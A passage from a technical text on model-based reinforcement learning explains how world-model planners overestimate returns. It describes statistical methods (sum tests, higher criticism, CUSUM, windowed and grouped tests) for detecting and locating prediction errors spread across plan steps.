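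An upper bound on the possible return can expose extreme value estimates. On one Walker2d dataset, the estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰, but if no reward exceeds 10 and γ is 0.99, no state can be worth more than 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. The average reward per step was 3.96 both in the learned model and in reality, so inflated rewards did not cause the error. Detecting smaller errors requires extending the plan or running a good policy in a simulator from the plan's last state.

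Another solution is to make the imagined runs longer, which reduces the weight of the final value. After H steps that weight is γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) let each run continue until the disagreement in an ensemble exceeds the highest level in the dataset. Many runs last hundreds of steps under this rule, and the average score on twelve datasets of simulated walking and running was 80.1. When they instead stopped runs at a disagreement level that 10% of the recorded data exceeds, the average score fell to 22.5 and the estimated values became far too high.

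Since prediction errors grow with the length of a run, this solution can bring back the early errors that keyframes are meant to avoid. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off between biased values in short runs and model errors in long ones. Jiang and colleagues can shorten their runs without this bias because their training algorithm compares the outcomes of runs and doesn't use a value function.

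### A gap in the wall

Now suppose the real grid has a gap in the wall in row 0, so "right" from (1,0) leads to (2,0). The world model predicts this correctly, but the value function is out of date and still gives (1,0) a value of 4 and (2,0) a value of 9. The gain at step 2 is 4, as it was with the solid wall. This time V is wrong, because (1,0) is now worth 8.

No calculation from the plan and V can distinguish the two grids, because the numbers are the same in both. Checks for unfamiliar moves don't help, because an unrecorded move is equally unfamiliar with or without a gap. A rule based on an old map would reject the shortcut even if the gap exists. Someone has to try the move in the real grid or in a simulator known to represent the wall correctly.

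Discarding the plan costs 4 points per episode, because the shortcut returns 7 and the long way returns 3. Trying it costs little here. If the wall is solid, the agent wastes one move, goes the long way around and still earns 2. Let p be the probability that the gap is real. One attempt is worthwhile on average if

4p > 1 − p,

which means p > 0.2. If the agent will make the trip N times, the threshold falls to 1/(4N + 1), or about 2.4% for ten trips. If a failed attempt would damage a robot at a cost of 100 points, however, p would have to exceed 0.96 for a single trip.

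Ni and colleagues show how caution can lower an agent's score, using an example in which the agent chooses between two levers 100 times. All its data come from one lever, which gives 1 point half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent never tries the other lever. If that lever gives 1 point 90% of the time, the agent misses out on about 40 points. An agent without the penalty tries both levers and then stays with the better one, so it loses only a little if the unknown lever is worse.

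The results on realistic tasks are more mixed. Adding a strong uncertainty penalty to the method lowered the average score on the twelve datasets from 80.1 to 57.4, but milder penalties hardly changed it. On one of the datasets, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Strong penalties lowered scores most where the recorded behavior was poor, which is also where an untried action is most likely to be an improvement.

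The same trade-off applies to HaWMPO's penalty for unreliable video. Chen and colleagues suggest that too strong a penalty discards imagined runs that are still useful despite visual flaws. So it seems better to set a suspicious plan aside for testing than to delete it, at least when a safe test is possible.

### Searching backward from the jump

Suppose transition t, from ŝₜ to ŝₜ₊₁, has the largest gain. The following procedure tests the possible causes separately:

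1. Start the reference from ŝₜ, apply the planned action and compare the next state with ŝₜ₊₁. If they differ, the transition is faulty.
2. If they match, compare the predicted reward with the real reward for the same state and action.
3. Run a good policy from ŝₜ₊₁ in the reference and compare its return with V(ŝₜ₊₁). A much lower return suggests that V overrates the state.
4. If the reward and the next value are right, V must underrate ŝₜ. Execute the plan's first t actions from the real starting state and compare the result with ŝₜ. If the states match, the plan has found a real opportunity and V needs updating.
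5. If the states differ, test transition t − 1 from its own predicted starting state, then t − 2, and so on until one fails.

A jump can have more than one cause. Correcting an error in the reward or the next value and recalculating the gain shows how much is still unexplained. For example, if the gain is 1 and the reward is 0.3 too high, 0.7 remains unexplained and the search should continue. In a random environment, each comparison needs repeated trials, and part of the gain may be luck.

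In the original grid with V = 0 everywhere, the jump comes after the fault. The largest gain is 9, at step 3. That move passes the first three tests, so V must be too low at (2,0). Executing the first two actions leaves the agent at (1,0) instead of (2,0), so there is an earlier fault. Testing step 2 from (1,0) then reveals the wall.

The first failed transition found in the backward search may not be the only one, because an earlier fault could have led the plan to that point. If replaying the actions before that transition produces a real state that matches the predicted one, the search can stop. Otherwise it continues backward.

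Testing one transition at a time is efficient when the fault is close to the jump. If the fault could be many steps back, bisection usually needs fewer checks. Sometimes every transition passes its test, but the replayed state still differs from the predicted one because errors too small for the test to detect have accumulated.

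## Errors spread over many steps

A backward search can start only where the predicted return jumps. Suppose the grid's world model has every wall right but predicts a reward of −0.9 for each move instead of −1. The seven-step route around the wall then has a predicted return of 3.7 instead of 3. With the real values, each of the seven gains is 0.1, or about 14% of the total, so correcting one transition leaves most of the error in place. On a route of 50 moves, the same bias would add 5 to the predicted return, which is more than the missing wall added.

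### A false gain below every alarm

An alarm that tests each step separately against a threshold c ignores every gain below c. Over H steps, the ignored gains can add up to almost H × c, which is 35 for a threshold of 0.7 and 50 steps.

The threshold can't be much lower because of noise. Suppose someone compares each predicted transition with a reference, and the comparisons have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If only 1 in 100 sound plans of 50 steps may trigger a false alarm, the threshold has to be about 3.5 standard deviations, or 0.7.

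A false gain of 5 spread evenly over the 50 steps is 0.1 per step, or 0.5 standard deviations of the noise, which is too small to notice at any one step. When the steps are summed, the false gains add up to 5, while the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of √50 × 0.2, or about 1.4, so the total false gain is about 3.5 standard deviations. If the whole gain were in a single step, it would be 25 standard deviations at that step. In general, a false gain G spread evenly over H steps with noise σ is G/(Hσ) standard deviations at each step and G/(√H σ) in the sum, so summing makes it √H times larger relative to the noise.

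The table gives the chance of detecting three kinds of false gain when each test has a false-alarm rate of 1% per plan.

| False gain in a 50-step plan | Testing each step | Testing the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, spread evenly | 6% | 89% |
| 5, in one step | almost 100% | 89% |
| 1, in one step | 93% | 5% |

The sum detects a total gain of 5 equally well no matter how the gain is divided among the steps. But it usually misses a single error of 1, because that is small compared with the combined noise of 50 steps.

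### Few large errors or many small ones

Testing the largest value works well when a few steps have large errors, but a test of a sum is better when many steps have small ones. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the two approaches on a related problem, testing whether any of p regression coefficients differ from zero. If at least about √p coefficients are nonzero, a sum-type test is close to optimal under some conditions on the data. If at most about the fourth root of p are nonzero, testing each coefficient separately is optimal. For 50 steps, these limits are about 7 and 3 faulty steps, but they are only a rough guide because the theory describes large p.

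Between the two limits, both kinds of test are less powerful than they could be, and sometimes they have no power at all. For this range, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a method based on *higher criticism*. This method counts how many results are moderately unusual and compares the count with what chance would produce. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would have produced about 12.5.

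Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this into a general test. Let F(α) be the fraction of n tests that are significant at level α. The statistic is the largest value, over a range of levels, of

√n [F(α) − α] / √(α(1 − α)).

Suppose 8 of a plan's 50 transitions look as suspicious as the worst 5% of sound transitions. A sound plan would average 2.5 such transitions, and the formula gives √50 × (0.16 − 0.05)/√(0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.6. Tukey regarded a value of 2 or more as significant at a single fixed level. Searching over many levels makes a high value more likely by chance, so it is safer to set the threshold by computing the statistic on sound plans.

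Donoho and Jin prove that, for large n, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does, even though the best test requires advance knowledge of how common and how large the errors are. There is also a range in which a test can detect that some errors exist but can't identify which results contain them. A planner's developer would then know that the plan contains faulty transitions without being able to list them.

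Neither the sum nor higher criticism uses the order of the steps. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting manufactured goods, does. It keeps a running total

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. Here xₜ is the error at step t, and k is an allowance, usually half the size of the error one wants to detect. Sound steps push the total back toward 0, while a run of small errors in the same direction makes it climb. Lecture slides by Bourazas explain that judging each point on its own is fine for large, abrupt shifts but throws away recent history, which helps to detect small, persistent ones.

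With k = 0.25 and h = 8, both in standard deviations of the noise, a sequence of sound steps raises a false alarm about once in 740 steps, the same rate as testing each step against a threshold of 3 standard deviations. But the cumulative sum detects a constant error of 0.5 standard deviations after about 29 steps on average, while the single-step test takes about 160. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, recommends cumulative sums for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The last step at which the total was 0 is a rough estimate of where the errors began.

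### Correlated errors

The advantage of summing depends on independent noise. If every pair of steps has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

Hσ² [1 + (H − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum over 50 steps rises from 1.4 to 3.4, so a false gain of 5 falls from 3.5 standard deviations to 1.5. Longer plans hardly help, because with a false gain of 0.1 per step, the total can't exceed 1.6 standard deviations however many steps there are. Such a correlation arises easily, for instance when every comparison uses the same slightly miscalibrated camera.

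*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for robots that don't carry out their commands exactly. Part of a world model's error is constant within a recording session but varies between sessions. No amount of data from a single session can reveal a fault smaller than this variation. The remedy is to record some normal operation in the same session and subtract its error. Higher criticism also needs adjusting for dependent errors, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites versions designed for correlated noise.

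Correlation between the errors in the gains can also help, because errors in the value function mostly cancel when the gains are summed. For a complete plan, this sum is the predicted return minus V(s₀). If V(s₀) is accurate to within 1, an excess of 5 is obvious even when the individual gains are too noisy to use.

As with a single jump, the excess could also be real, in this case an improvement of 0.1 at each of 50 steps. Executing the whole plan, or running it in a good simulator, would show whether it is.

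### Why a search spreads its errors

Ordinary optimization can spread a planner's errors thinly over many steps in two ways, even if the planner has no intention of avoiding detection.

First, a systematic bias inflates the predicted return at every step. If a world model underestimates friction, it predicts that each push moves the object slightly too far, and a plan gains from this error every time it pushes. A search that maximizes total predicted return does not favor one large false gain over many small ones. It would choose a plan that falsely gains 0.1 at each of 50 steps, for a total of 5, over one that falsely gains 4 from a wall missing from the model.

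The second is that many penalties make concentrated errors more expensive. Let dₜ be the size of the model error that a plan uses at step t, and let bₜ be the false return it gains per unit of error. Suppose the planner subtracts a squared penalty with strength λ, so it maximizes

Σ (bₜdₜ − λdₜ²).

The best choice is dₜ = bₜ/(2λ). If every step offers the same benefit, the plan has the same error at every step. This happens because a squared penalty is almost flat near 0, so a small enough error always adds more benefit than penalty. A total error of 5 has a squared penalty of 25 in one step, but 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 when spread evenly over 50 steps.

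The round-trip check has this kind of penalty because it averages the squared mismatch over a plan's blocks. With five blocks, a mismatch of 5 in one block gives a penalty of 25/5 = 5, while a mismatch of 1 in each block gives a penalty of 1. A fixed per-step threshold goes further and doesn't penalize errors below it at all. Lee and colleagues' penalty on uneven attribution maps explicitly favors small errors spread over many steps. Such penalties can still be useful for planning because they limit the total error, but a plan produced under one is poorly suited to a search for its single worst step. Penalizing the absolute size of each error removes the preference for spreading errors out, since a total error of 5 then gets the same penalty however it is divided among the steps.

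### A shared cause on Wall

The failures on Wall show why it is sometimes wrong to blame a single step. In the Wall training data, the stored positions changed by only half as much as the agent moved in the video frames. Tian and colleagues found that the world model learned from both with a normal validation loss. The model underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The planner compensated with actions that were too large, so a plan meant to move the agent 10 units moved it about 20.

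This error affects every transition in which the agent moves. Each of a plan's five blocks would get about a fifth of the blame, and repairing one would leave the other four wrong, whereas correcting the position labels repairs them all. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions from the simulator, the adversarial rate of ordinary CEM (the share of solved problems that its final plan loses) fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

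The extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. On 50 problems, the same fine-tuning succeeded 42% of the time with the original labels and 84% with the corrected ones. The plans on Wall are short, so they illustrate a shared cause rather than a small error hidden among hundreds of steps. A longer plan with the same kind of fault would have both problems.

### How small errors accumulate

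An error can also be small where it starts and large by the end of the plan. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, separate the two effects. Let δₜ be the difference between the predicted and real states after t steps, and let εₜ be the new error that the model makes at step t. To a first approximation,

δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where the matrix Jₜ describes how the model's prediction at step t changes with a small change in the state it starts from. Every new error passes through all the later matrices before it reaches the end of the plan.

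In a simple example with single numbers in place of matrices, every step adds an error of 0.1. If each step also multiplies the existing error by 1.05, the total after 50 steps is about 21. If it leaves the existing error unchanged, the total is 5, and if it multiplies it by 0.95, the total is about 1.8. In the first case, the error from step 1 has grown 11-fold by the end, so it adds far more to the total than an equal error at step 50, even though a list of one-step errors would rank the two equally.

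Zhang and colleagues built a world model, SALT, whose matrices depend on the actions but not on the state, and trained it on sequences of its own predictions. They compared it with LeWM, the model from *LeWorldModel*, on four tasks. SALT's one-step errors were 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as LeWM's, but its average success rate was 92.7%, compared with 82.7% for LeWM. Over 20 steps on PushT, the accumulated error grew 6.3-fold with SALT and 12.8-fold with LeWM.

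Accumulated error doesn't explain the whole difference. On Cube, the two models had similar errors over much of the horizon, but SALT succeeded 94.0% of the time and LeWM 67.3%. The training method matters too. Training on longer predictions raised SALT's average success from 84.4% to 92.7% but lowered LeWM's from 82.7% to 77.8%. (Zhang and colleagues trained one model of each kind per task, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.)

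Zhang and colleagues detected many of LeWM's failures on Cube by comparing the cost the model predicted for the end of a plan with the cost it predicted after seeing the real result. In 23.3% of LeWM's episodes, the robot failed and the second cost was more than five times the first. With SALT, this happened in 2.0% of episodes. Because the comparison covers a whole plan, it can detect an accumulated error that isn't apparent in any single step.

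Tian and colleagues report another case in which better prediction didn't make planning safer. Recalculating some normalization statistics in the released TwoRoom model cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

There are also theoretical bounds on how much return accumulated errors can cost. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive one for models that predict the states of connected nodes, such as tools that call each other. Suppose the error grows by a factor of at most ρ at each step. Apart from constants and a separate term for reward errors, the bound on the lost return is

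Σ γᵗ (ρᵗ − 1)/(ρ − 1),

summed over t from 0 to H − 1. This is the discounted sum of the accumulated errors. With γ = 0.99, extending the plan from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the bound by about 9 if ρ = 0.9 and by about 46 if ρ = 1.05.

Their analysis also shows that when a model predicts both the nodes and the connections between them, errors that would shrink on their own can grow because each kind causes the other. Suppose each kind of error is multiplied by 0.9 at every step on its own, and each also adds 0.2 times its size to the other. The combined error then grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so someone who tested each kind of prediction separately would wrongly conclude that long plans are safe.

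Such bounds describe the worst case and don't reliably predict which models will fail. Song and Cai tested seven kinds of graph. The kind in which every node connects to every other had by far the largest estimated growth factor, but it also had the lowest median error after 32 steps, and its predictions never diverged. Another kind had an estimated factor about a ninth as large, and its predictions diverged in all three runs.

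### Stopping a prediction early

Stopping a prediction when the model becomes uncertain can limit how much error accumulates. Ni and colleagues do this when they train policies, using the highest ensemble disagreement in the recorded data as the threshold. Lowering the threshold so that 0.1% of the recorded data exceeded it reduced the average score from 80.1 to 69.6, and lowering it further, so that 1% exceeded it, reduced the score to 45.1.

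They also normalize the signals inside the network to limit how far the model can move a state in one step. Without this normalization, predicted states in one test grew out of control after about 10 steps. Over H steps, a state can still move up to H times the limit, by the same arithmetic as for per-step alarms, so normalization prevents runaway growth but not slow drift.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses a similar rule while training the world model itself. Its model of a four-legged robot predicts a sequence step by step and stops when the average disagreement among five output networks is too high. The sequences become longer as the model improves. The table compares this rule with two fixed sequence lengths.

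| Training sequences | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Prediction steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stopped by uncertainty | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on 8-step sequences was the most accurate over 32 steps and the least accurate over 160. So even a 32-step test can lead to choosing the wrong model for a much longer plan.

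Both rules apply to the uncertainty of one step at a time, so a sequence that stays just below the limit can continue indefinitely. A *cumulative budget* would prevent this by adding up how far each step's disagreement exceeds its usual level and stopping when the total is too large. Suppose the usual level is 1 and the per-step limit is 3. A sequence with a disagreement of 2.5 at every step never reaches the limit, but it uses up a budget of 60 after 40 steps.

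Ni and colleagues found that cutting useful predictions short during training did more harm than letting them continue, which suggests caution about using a tight budget there. A budget is less risky for diagnosis, because exceeding it only means that someone should check the plan. Like any measure based on disagreement, it still misses errors that all the models share.

### Testing windows of transitions

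A middle option between testing single steps and testing the whole plan is to test *windows* of w consecutive steps. The reference starts from the plan's predicted state at the beginning of the window and executes the next w actions. The test then compares the plan and the reference on the values of their end states and the rewards along the way.

The table assumes the same noise as before. It gives the size, in standard deviations, of a spread error of 0.1 per step and of a single error of 1 somewhere in the window.

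| Steps in the window | Spread error | Single error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Longer windows are better at detecting the spread error but locate it less precisely. A positive result for a 25-step window narrows the search to 25 steps, and dividing the window further soon makes the evidence too weak to use. Longer windows are worse at both detecting and locating the single error. A sensible compromise is to test windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, with somewhat higher thresholds to allow for the extra tests.

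Executing the window on a real robot can give better results than the table suggests, because measurement error affects only the ends of the window. Suppose a camera locates an arm to within 1 mm, and the model's prediction drifts by 0.2 mm per step. The camera can't detect the drift in a single step, but after 50 steps it is 10 mm. With a second model as the reference, results can be worse than the table suggests, because that model's own errors accumulate along the window.

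The strongest experimental evidence on windows comes from the robot study by Li and colleagues. They distorted a robot's commands, for example by rotating or scaling every movement, and tested whether a world model could be used to detect the distortion from windows of executed transitions. In their theory, detection depends on the number of transitions multiplied by the square of the distortion's size, so a distortion half as large needs four times as many transitions. They tried 254 distortions on three simulated tasks. With windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC was within 0.05 of the predicted one every time.

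Li and colleagues calculated how each kind of distortion would shift the model's predictions and measured how far the errors pointed that way. This was important because adding up the squared prediction errors, which ignores their direction, gave an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60 for the weakest distortions. If a fault makes the robot move less than it should, the squared error can fall, because small movements are easier to predict. Direction also matters in the 50-step plan with a false gain of 0.1 per step. Its signed errors add up to 3.5 standard deviations, but the sum of its squared errors is only about 1.25 standard deviations above normal.

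The method looks for when a fault began by measuring the evidence for it since each possible starting point. This works like a cumulative sum but doesn't require guessing the size of the fault in advance. The method takes longer to raise an alarm for a weak fault because it has to collect more evidence.

### Grouping errors by cause

Errors with a shared cause may be scattered through a plan, so looking at one window of steps can miss the pattern. Grouping the transitions by action, region of the state space or object involved can then be more useful. Suppose eight plans contain 100 moves to the right, and the model overestimates each by 0.1 on average, again with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. The average error over the 100 moves has a standard error of 0.02, and the bias is 5 times that. If moves to the left have an average error near 0, the fault probably concerns moving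 right, although nobody can tell which individual moves the noise made look worse.

On Wall, a plot of real movement against predicted movement would have been enough to identify the fault as one of scale, because the points would lie near a line with a slope of 2. No ranking of the blocks could have shown this. Grouping can lead to false discoveries, because with enough ways to divide the data, some group will look unusual by chance. Choosing the groups in advance or confirming a finding on new transitions reduces this risk.

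Li and colleagues estimate the cause directly. In tests that combined two kinds of distortion, their method identified the dominant one in 59 of 64 cases. It then corrected the robot's commands without changing the world model. On PushT, the success rate rose from 65.0% to 86.2%, close to the 87.3% achieved without distortion. On Cube, it rose less, from 37.8% to 43.2%, partly because some corrected commands exceeded the robot's limits.

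They also tested a real arm with its base joint turned by 10 degrees, a fault that the joint's sensor didn't register. The method estimated 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera's images. Correcting for this reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's normal variation. The method needs executed transitions and a list of possible distortions, so it can't diagnose a plan that exists only in the model. But it can detect some faults outside the list by checking for errors that none of the listed distortions explains.
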